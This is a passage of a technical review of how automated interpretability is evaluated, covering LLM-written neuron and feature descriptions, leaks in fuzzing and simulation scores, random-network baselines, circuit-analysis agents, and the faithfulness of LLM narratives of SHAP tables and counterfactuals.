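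The choice of passages explains how such a description can score well. GPT-4 simulated each neuron on ten passages, five chosen because the neuron was most active on them and five chosen at random. Take a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the score suffers only if that year turns up in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the probability is

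1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The description would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately including examples of everything the description covers. They also note that many descriptions are too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

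### Detection and fuzzing

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so later work has mostly described the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE can have millions of features, and predicting a number for every token becomes expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper tests based on yes/no questions. In their pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short passages on which a feature was active and describes the feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features. A language model then acts as scorer in one of two tests:

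- In detection, the scorer reads the description and several passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature was active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

One common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of active items accepted + share of inactive items rejected).

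Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when one kind of item is more common. With 20 active items and 5 inactive ones, a scorer that labeled every item active would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.5.

A description can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a feature might respond to the word "the" only in legal documents, while its description mentions only the word. In fuzzing, the marks are on "the" in active passages and mostly on other words in inactive ones, so the scorer can use the description to answer correctly. In detection, nearly every passage contains "the", so the scorer accepts nearly all of them. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

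A language model's description of a neuron or feature depends partly on which passages the model is shown. If they include only the strongest activations, the description tends to be accurate for those but too narrow to cover weaker ones. Sampling evenly from strong and weak activations can make the description too broad to be informative.

#### A language model on both sides

The same language model often writes the descriptions and grades them, as GPT-4 did for Bills and colleagues. If the grade is based on the target model's activations, a mistaken description that doesn't fit them still scores poorly, even when the writer and grader share the mistake. Shared mistakes are more likely to go undetected when the grade depends only on the language model's opinion.

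Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes competing descriptions of a feature and ranks them by seven measures. One is a detection test whose right answers come from the target model. Another, which they call fuzzing, highlights random tokens in passages where the feature was active and asks a language model whether, according to the description, those tokens caused the activation. It counts every "yes" as a success, but since the tokens are random, a "yes" may well be wrong. A scorer that always agreed would give every description a perfect score.

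The headline comparison is also weaker evidence for revision than it appears. For each feature, the agent writes a one-pass description and then revises it up to four times. A revised version ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guide, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But if all five versions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time. By this standard, revision made little difference with Gemini or Claude, and GPT-4o mini's first attempt did better than chance. Revision did help with individual features. One was first described as expressing knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it actually depended on informal French. Comparing only the final version with the original would show how often revision helps.

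### Passing the test without reading the description

Even when the answers come from the target, the way a program builds the test can reveal them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such leaks by computing explanation-free baselines, the scores that simple rules reach without reading the explanation. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of model components and test results. In 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of 500 random SAE features from GPT-2 small, the scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

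#### How the marks give the answer away

In a passage where the feature was active, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. An inactive passage has no such tokens, so the software marks a number of other tokens equal to the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which aren't marked in active passages, so inactive passages tend to get more marks. For example, if a typical active passage has four active tokens and only two reach the 30% threshold, it gets two marks and each inactive passage gets four. In the stored tests, active passages averaged 1.9 marks and inactive passages averaged 3.6.

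The counting rule accepts a passage if its number of marks differs from n. In one test, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so the rule classified all 25 items correctly.

A scorer wouldn't normally know n, so 0.969 somewhat overstates the rule's performance. Chen also tried a version that uses only the marks visible in the test and accepts any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked one, which scored 0.905. Because Chen found this rule after looking at the data, a fair test needed new features. On 500 new features, the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests for Gemma, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

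The position of the marks also helps reveal which passages are active. Neuronpedia cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. That token is almost never marked in inactive passages, because the software restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time and keeps choosing the same other positions. Accepting every passage with a mark on the ninth token scores 0.979. Newer software from the group that introduced fuzzing no longer centres the passages by default, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive passage, which is just as easy to exploit.

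Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction is probably right, since a fixed version of the software produced the same marks and also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 stored tests.

Simulation tests have similar problems. The table compares rules and language models on the same data, using balanced accuracy for fuzzing and correlation for simulation. Jev, which appears in one row, is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

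| Test | Rule that never reads the description | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Accept if the number of marks differs from n | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Accept if the number of marks differs from n | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 small | Predict activity on the middle token only | 0.720 | 0.478 (Jev) |
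| Simulation, GPT-2 XL | Predict activity throughout the first five passages in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

The last row uses 400 neurons from the 2023 study, whose files list the five most active passages first. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have used it. The rule succeeds because knowing which passages are active adds a lot to the score, even without knowing which words are responsible. A description that names the topic of those passages can gain as much without using the order. Chen therefore suggests reporting separately how well a scorer ranks the tokens within each passage.

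#### Did the language models use these clues?

A rule can exploit a leak that the language models did not use. Chen found some evidence that Gemini used the position of the marks. Gemini accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those passages may also have been harder to judge. The difference for Llama was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to count the marks.

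Chen then removed the clues by giving inactive passages the same patterns of marks as active ones. The two rules fell to chance, at 0.499 and 0.494, but Llama's score changed by only 0.001, so it evidently hadn't depended on the clues. The leak still matters because a score of 0.84 alone doesn't show whether the description contributed to it.

A scorer trained on Neuronpedia's passages may learn to predict which tokens activate a feature without using the feature's description. Chen trained a small model on this task. It scored 0.526 on new features when it had the descriptions during training and testing, and 0.438 when it never had them.

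#### Shuffled explanations

Replacing an explanation with a shuffled one and grading again directly tests whether the score depends on the explanation. Chen did this with "natural windows", new 64-token passages from the web, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Rules based on position scored close to zero on these passages. Over 49 features, Jev's simulations had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it read the real explanations and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. The real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. The open model Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar but smaller gap, with average correlations of 0.194 and 0.019.

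These results show that a language model can use a description to predict activations and that a test can measure this, but they don't establish that 0.331 is typical. Jev's developer has not disclosed how it works, and the features all come from one SAE on one small model.

Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's passages, at 0.478, but centring apparently wasn't the reason. When Chen varied passage length and centring separately, shorter passages raised the score by 0.084 and centring had almost no effect.

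#### Published rankings

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare SAEs or methods of writing descriptions, and a leak that raises every score equally wouldn't change the order. Chen says the results don't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages agreed fairly well with its ranking on natural windows (rank correlation 0.73) and less well with the ranking from the middle-token rule (0.51). In one published comparison, an SAE with 131,000 features beat one with 16,000 by 0.03 on fuzzing. Removing the clues from the marks changed this gap by only 0.004.

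This is limited reassurance, because when Chen deliberately planted a position clue in the data for half of the features, the test for distorted rankings failed to detect it in any of 200 attempts. Rankings can also change for other reasons. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that pipeline settings affected scores more than SAE design did, and that fuzzing was the least stable measure. Scores from two pipelines are therefore hard to compare even if neither has a leak.

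### Descriptions of random networks

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the target has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then described and graded 100 features from each SAE. Fuzzing scores were about the same for the trained and random versions of the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), but higher for the trained versions of the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation, so the network could not recognise repeated words.

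The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been correct. Most of these features responded to only one or a few tokens, and even a random network passes on some information about each word it receives. If a feature responds to "Tuesday", "the word Tuesday" describes it accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Features in the random models stayed simple, but a fuzzing score doesn't capture this difference.

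*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their findings with those from randomised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual statistical analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

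For neural networks, the proposed test applies the same method to the trained target and to B copies with random parameters. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the target) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four match the target, since (1 + 4)/101 is just under 0.05. Twenty copies are enough if none match.

The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations. At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing but were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the word representations that enter the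 network. The comparison shows only that a probe's success at those layers is not evidence of further processing.

Shuffling the explanations tests whether the score depends on the description, while randomising the target network tests whether the score depends on the network's training. Heap and colleagues' descriptions would presumably pass the shuffling test even for the random networks, because the description "the word Tuesday" does help predict the behaviour of a feature that responds to that word.

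*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random-network test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. The paper also exempts exploratory work meant only to generate hypotheses. This exemption would cover a guide's first description of a feature, but not a claim that the description is right.

### What a component does

The inputs that activate a component don't show what it contributes to the output. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. "Full stops" would correctly describe the neuron either way, and a simulation based on that description could score perfectly without distinguishing the two functions.

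#### Changing the neuron

Huang and colleagues tested the causal role of neurons by copying activations from one prompt to another. Suppose a neuron represents years. The researchers give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the value it had for the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on this neuron for the year, it should now output 2001.

The experiment used groups of neurons for several concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. Choosing neurons by the GPT-4 scores of their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random on every task except numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose measured activity best matched the relevant words worked much better on every task. The activations therefore contained useful information about which neurons mattered, but most of it was missing from the descriptions and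 their scores.

Part of the problem may be that these explanations describe neurons one at a time. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. A description of one neuron might therefore be accurate but useless to someone who wants to edit the model.

Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which evaluates descriptions of SAE features by the features' effects on the output. They change a feature's activity while the target writes, then measure how much more plausible the description becomes to a language model that reads the resulting text. One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. Intervention scores should be compared only when the interventions are equally strong. A strong enough intervention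 on any feature may make the target repeat a few words, which are easy to describe but reveal little about the feature's normal role.

#### Generating new inputs

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check descriptions of neurons in image classifiers by generating new pictures:

1. Select neurons that respond much more strongly to some pictures than to most others, and collect the 20 pictures that activate each one most.
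2. Group the relevant parts of these pictures and match each group to phrases from a fixed list, using CLIP, a model that compares images with text.
3. Have an image generator draw each phrase, and run the classifier on the results.

The activation rate is the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary pictures. For one neuron, CLIP suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the pictures of beards and 0.98 for the pictures of coats, so "small round beards" was probably a wrong guess.

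On the classifier ResNet-50, the method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But it discards every phrase that scores below the initial average and then averages the rest. If four phrases had rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, discarding the two below their average of 0.6 would raise the average to 0.9 without improving any description. Without this verification step, the method averaged 73%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with 58%, although it still leaves out neurons with no clear preference. Filtering out bad descriptions is useful, but a fair report would also give the share of neurons left without a description.

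The generated pictures show whether a concept is enough to activate the neuron, but not whether the description is too narrow. A neuron that responded to any fur would also give "curly dense coat" a high rate, and detecting this would require pictures of smooth-coated dogs. Image generators also add whatever usually accompanies a concept, such as the sea around a snorkel, so the neuron could be responding to the dog rather than its coat. The average rate fell to 75% on a classifier trained on satellite images, which look quite unlike the generator's pictures.

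Ji and colleagues call this an intervention, but it changes the input rather than the neuron. In a separate experiment, they switched off a neuron that responded to cats' eyes. The classifier's accuracy fell mainly on cats and their relatives, which is direct evidence that it uses the neuron to recognise them.

### An agent for circuits

A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together. A well-known example in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

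Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an agent could work out such roles for itself. They chose six published circuit analyses and told the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which components belonged to each circuit. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas before settling on a description. It could see where a head attended, which words an intermediate result favoured, and how the output changed when a component's activation was replaced with one from a different prompt. Claude then grouped the components by function.

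The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per component analysis. A simpler system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and had it write each description in a single pass. GPT-5 graded both systems by matching their descriptions to those in the published papers. Neither system fully reproduced the human analyses, and the agent did about as well as the simpler system.

Haklay and colleagues emphasise that the grading ignores how a system reached its answer, although another reading is that the extra experiments were not worth much. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of prompts, which the one-pass system could not do, but got no credit for this. The grading is also coarse, because GPT-5 had to match each description to one of only two to seven published roles. In the task with two roles, random matching would be right about half the time.

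#### Memory and guesswork

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit in GPT-2 small without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number with their published roles. GPT-5, the grader, also seemed to have memorised the paper describing the circuit. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms.

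A model can also guess the answer without having memorised it. Claude proposed an algorithm much like the published one, before seeing any experimental results, for a task in which the target model has to remember which object is in which box. Researchers have studied only a few circuits in detail, and the components of those circuits tend to play similar roles, so a plausible guess is more likely to be right.

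To see how much Claude relied on the data, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones:

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result.

Performance on the GPT-2 circuit hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then dropped sharply, so memory alone can't explain the results. Below 0.7, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the original pattern may still have been recognisable through the noise. A cleaner test would use circuits that nobody had described before Claude was trained.

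#### When the published answer is doubtful

The human analyses aren't always right either. A published study of the language model Pythia-160M described one head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. It may behave as described on the original task and differently elsewhere, in which case no single label is quite right. A grader that treats the published label as correct would penalize the agent for reporting what its experiments found.

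#### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the target's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). Each time, they measure how far the target's probabilities for the next word move, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when nothing changes. The distance between two heads is the average:

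distance = ½ × (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV).

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which lies between −1 and 1. The table gives the average score across heads for each grouping, and the figures for the two systems are also averaged over repeated runs.

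| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task and usually worse than the published analyses. Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to match the published ones more closely, except on Pythia-160M, where there was almost no relationship. The results varied a lot between runs, so the test could help researchers choose the best of several runs.

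The silhouette score depends only on which heads are grouped together, so swapping can't replace a test of the descriptions. If the agent had grouped the name movers correctly but described them all as attending to the previous token, the score would have been the same.

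## Putting an existing explanation into words

Sometimes another method has already explained the target model, and the language model only has to put the result into prose. It receives attribution scores or a set of counterfactuals and writes a few sentences for someone who can't read a technical chart, such as a rejected loan applicant. The prose may not match the technical explanation, which may itself be wrong about the target model.

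### One table, two tests

Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk that an applicant will default. It starts at 25%, adds 25 points if the applicant has less than £1,000 in savings and 20 points if the loan runs for more than 36 months, and ignores income. One applicant earns £24,000, has £500 in savings and wants a 48-month loan, so the model puts her risk at 70%, compared with an average of 40%. The scores in this invented table add up to the 30-point difference.

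| Feature | Attribution | Predicted risk after changing only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Loan of 48 months | +12 points | 50% (24 months) |
| Savings of £500 | +10 points | 45% (£5,000) |
| Income of £24,000 | +8 points | 70% (£40,000) |

The scores come from a version of SHAP. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order. This version estimates the features it hasn't yet revealed from the ones it has. Suppose low savings add 25 points to the predicted risk, and 28% of all applicants have low savings, but 92% of those with this applicant's income do. If SHAP reveals income before savings, the expected risk rises by 25 × (0.92 − 0.28) = 16 points. If it reveals savings first, income adds nothing. Income therefore gets an average score of 8 points, even though the model never uses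 it.

A narrator might write, "The length of your loan raised your risk the most, followed by your low savings and your income of £24,000." This matches the table. But if the applicant doubled her income, the model would still put her risk at 70%. The order is also misleading, because increasing her savings would lower her risk more than shortening the loan would.

Now suppose the narrator adds "because higher income lowers risk". The added reason may be true of borrowers in general, but it is false of this model. Comparing the prose with the table can't reveal the mistake, because the table has one score for one income and no information about other incomes. Narrators often add such reasons, which help turn a list into a story. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which a football team's failure to score lowers its predicted chance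 of an individual award, and the narrative adds that goals usually decide such awards.

### Errors of sign, rank and value

Researchers can automate the comparison between prose and table. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models narrate SHAP tables for 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. Each narrative had to cover the three features with the largest scores. Another language model, which didn't see the table, extracted each feature's value, direction and rank from the narrative for comparison with the table. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

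| Narrator | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The smaller models copied most numbers correctly but often got the sign wrong, which reversed the direction of a feature's effect. In 86% of all sign errors, a model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. For example, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini said that it raised the risk, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability. More women than men had one to five years of experience, which helps explain why GPT-4o mini got the sign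 of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". These statements do more damage than the error rates suggest, because readers could learn something unexpected about the target model from a counterintuitive score. When the narrator replaces that score with common sense, readers get only what they already believed.

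Some narrators also invented reasons when the table contained none. In a third of the school cases, all three top features pointed towards passing. The threshold for remedial classes was a predicted risk of only 10%, so the model could flag a student whose main features were favourable. Both Mistral models described favourable features as risks, and students who had never failed a class were told they had "faced challenges in the past".

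Feeding the errors back to the narrator removes most of them. In a study by He and Martens, 30 of 100 narratives about four features each contained at least one error. After two rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three still did. The starting batch was the worst of four, which left more room for improvement. Adding an agent that suggested ways to make the text flow better left 25 or 28 faulty narratives, depending on the design. This agent might suggest grouping similar features together, which disrupted the feature ranking, or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense.

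### When the table doesn't match the target

He and Martens measure faithfulness against the SHAP table and assume that the table is faithful to the model. Two other studies suggest that this assumption can be far from true. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared attribution rankings with how sensitive models were to each feature. On housing data, the rank correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, where 1 means perfect agreement. On wine data, with eleven correlated chemical measurements, the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.31. Correlated features also caused the problem in the loan example.

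*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The size of the scores was weakly correlated with the size of the effects (0.26 and 0.28), and the sign of the scores had no reliable relationship to the direction of the effects. In this setting, a written explanation that reported every sign correctly would still give readers no useful information about direction.

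Ratings of the prose are unlikely to reveal such problems. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) compared explanations of energy forecasts that language models wrote with and without attribution scores. GPT-4o's rating for relevance to experts rose from 3.79 out of 5 without the scores to 4.13 with them, while Llama 3's did not improve significantly. A language model can evidently write a well-rated explanation without any attributions.

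### Several counterfactuals in one summary

Tested counterfactuals are a safer starting point than attributions because someone has already run the target on each one. But a narrator can lose this advantage when it summarises several of them. Fredes Cáceres (2024), in *LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, gives the example of a married man of 41 with a school education and a blue-collar job at a private employer, who works 30 hours a week. A classifier predicts that he earns less than $50,000. Each of these five edits changes the prediction:

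- professional school, and 16 hours a week
- divorced, and a professional occupation
- a bachelor's degree, and 19 hours a week
- self-employed, and female
- a doctorate

In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) had GPT-4o list the main causes, write code to count how many counterfactuals contained each one, and then write advice for the user. For this man, the advice listed divorce, a professional occupation and self-employment as separate causes, although each had changed together with something else, and self-employment may have had no effect. According to the advice, divorced people earn more "even with the same education and occupation", but the edit that included divorce also changed the occupation. The advice also listed working more hours as something that can help, although the only edits to his hours reduced them. It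 left out gender, so a reader wouldn't know that the classifier might use it. Making each of the eight paired changes on its own and querying the classifier would show which ones are enough to change the prediction.

At the end of their procedure, Fredes and Vitrià did query the classifier, to test a new counterfactual that GPT-4o wrote from the original case, the summary and a description of the dataset. With the simplest prompts, the classifier gave the desired label in 86% of 100 cases when the summary covered one counterfactual, 84% when it covered three and 93% when it covered five. But the study has no baseline without a summary, and GPT-4o could have guessed on its own that degrees and professional jobs go with higher incomes. In the worked example, the new counterfactual changed the man's education, occupation and type of employment together, so the flipped prediction doesn't show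 that the summary was right about any one of them.

### Turning removed films into a sentence

Counterfactuals for recommender systems can be much longer. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) trained a film recommender on the MovieLens-1M dataset and asked which films they would have to remove from a user's viewing history for the top recommendation to drop out of the top five. They compared seven methods of finding such sets, which contained 10 to 21 films on average, a longer list than most users would want to read.

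A small language model therefore turns the list into a sentence. It receives only the genres and release years of up to 20 of the removed films and up to 20 of the films left in the history. The titles are left out so that the model can't use information about them from its training. A typical result is "Because you watched comedy and drama films from 1990s".

Correctness is the share of the removed films that fit the sentence. Informativeness subtracts the share of the remaining films that fit it:

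informativeness = (share of removed films that fit) − (share of remaining films that fit).

The sentence about comedies and dramas fitted 53% of the removed films but also 45% of the others, so its informativeness was only 0.08. "Drama films from 1960s to 1990s" scored much better, at 0.40, because it fitted 50% of the removed films and 10% of the others.

To improve the sentences, Cahlik and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, with a prompted language model judging which was better. For the final evaluation, they trained small classifiers on human labels, so that a model couldn't score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. On 100 held-out examples for each task, the classifiers were right 92% of the time about whether a film fitted a sentence and 91% about whether a sentence was well written. The judge gave "drama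 films from 1960s to 1990s" a correctness score of 0.83, while the classifier gave it 0.50.

Preference training raised correctness in 20 of the 21 combinations of language model and counterfactual method. Across all 21, average correctness rose from 0.36 to 0.43, but average informativeness rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. Much of the improvement therefore came from broader sentences that also fitted more of the remaining films. In the most extreme case, correctness rose from 0.32 to 0.52 but informativeness rose only from 0.11 to 0.13, so the share of remaining films that fitted the sentence must have risen from 21% to 39%. Average linguistic quality fell from 0.79 to 0.75.

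Cahlik and colleagues conclude that such summaries can make counterfactuals more accessible without losing their causal grounding. Their measurements support only the claim that the sentences partly match the lists. The recommender changed its output when a particular set of films was removed, and a sentence that fits less than half of that set describes a different removal. Testing the sentence would require removing every film that fits it, rerunning the recommender, and comparing the result with the result of removing the same number of other films.

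### What readers gain

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found narratives more convincing than the bare explanation in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. Narratives of SHAP scores also tended to greatly improve users' objective understanding of the model's reasoning. This improvement is the best evidence for narration because it concerns what users understood, not just how they felt about the text.

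Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured people's understanding only by asking them how well they understood. They showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. But the researchers also prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant accuracy improvements, and in one text it wrote that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That figure could increase a reader's trust even if they learnt nothing from the chart.

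Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether narratives help with tasks that have right answers. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which received a forecast of a household's electricity use with its SHAP scores. In one task, a test of counterfactual simulatability, they predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay similar after a change to the inputs. They were right 53% of the time with the scores alone and 58% when a narrative was added, a difference that could be due to chance. In another task, they estimated the size of the forecast's error. A narrative about a different week raised their confidence about as much as one about the correct week, and neither improved accuracy.

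These readers could already interpret the scores, so the study doesn't contradict the gains in understanding among people who couldn't. People may still rely on narratives too much. In an experiment with 320 people, Marusich and colleagues found that narratives made participants follow a prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, without making their decisions more accurate. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions there, so there was no technical explanation for the narratives to match.

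A narrative that matches its table can also hide a problem with the input. Lukassen and colleagues altered past electricity use to make it unrealistically low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, then computed new forecasts and SHAP scores. The language models recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with narratives that described the new scores as if nothing were wrong. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that systems show a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.
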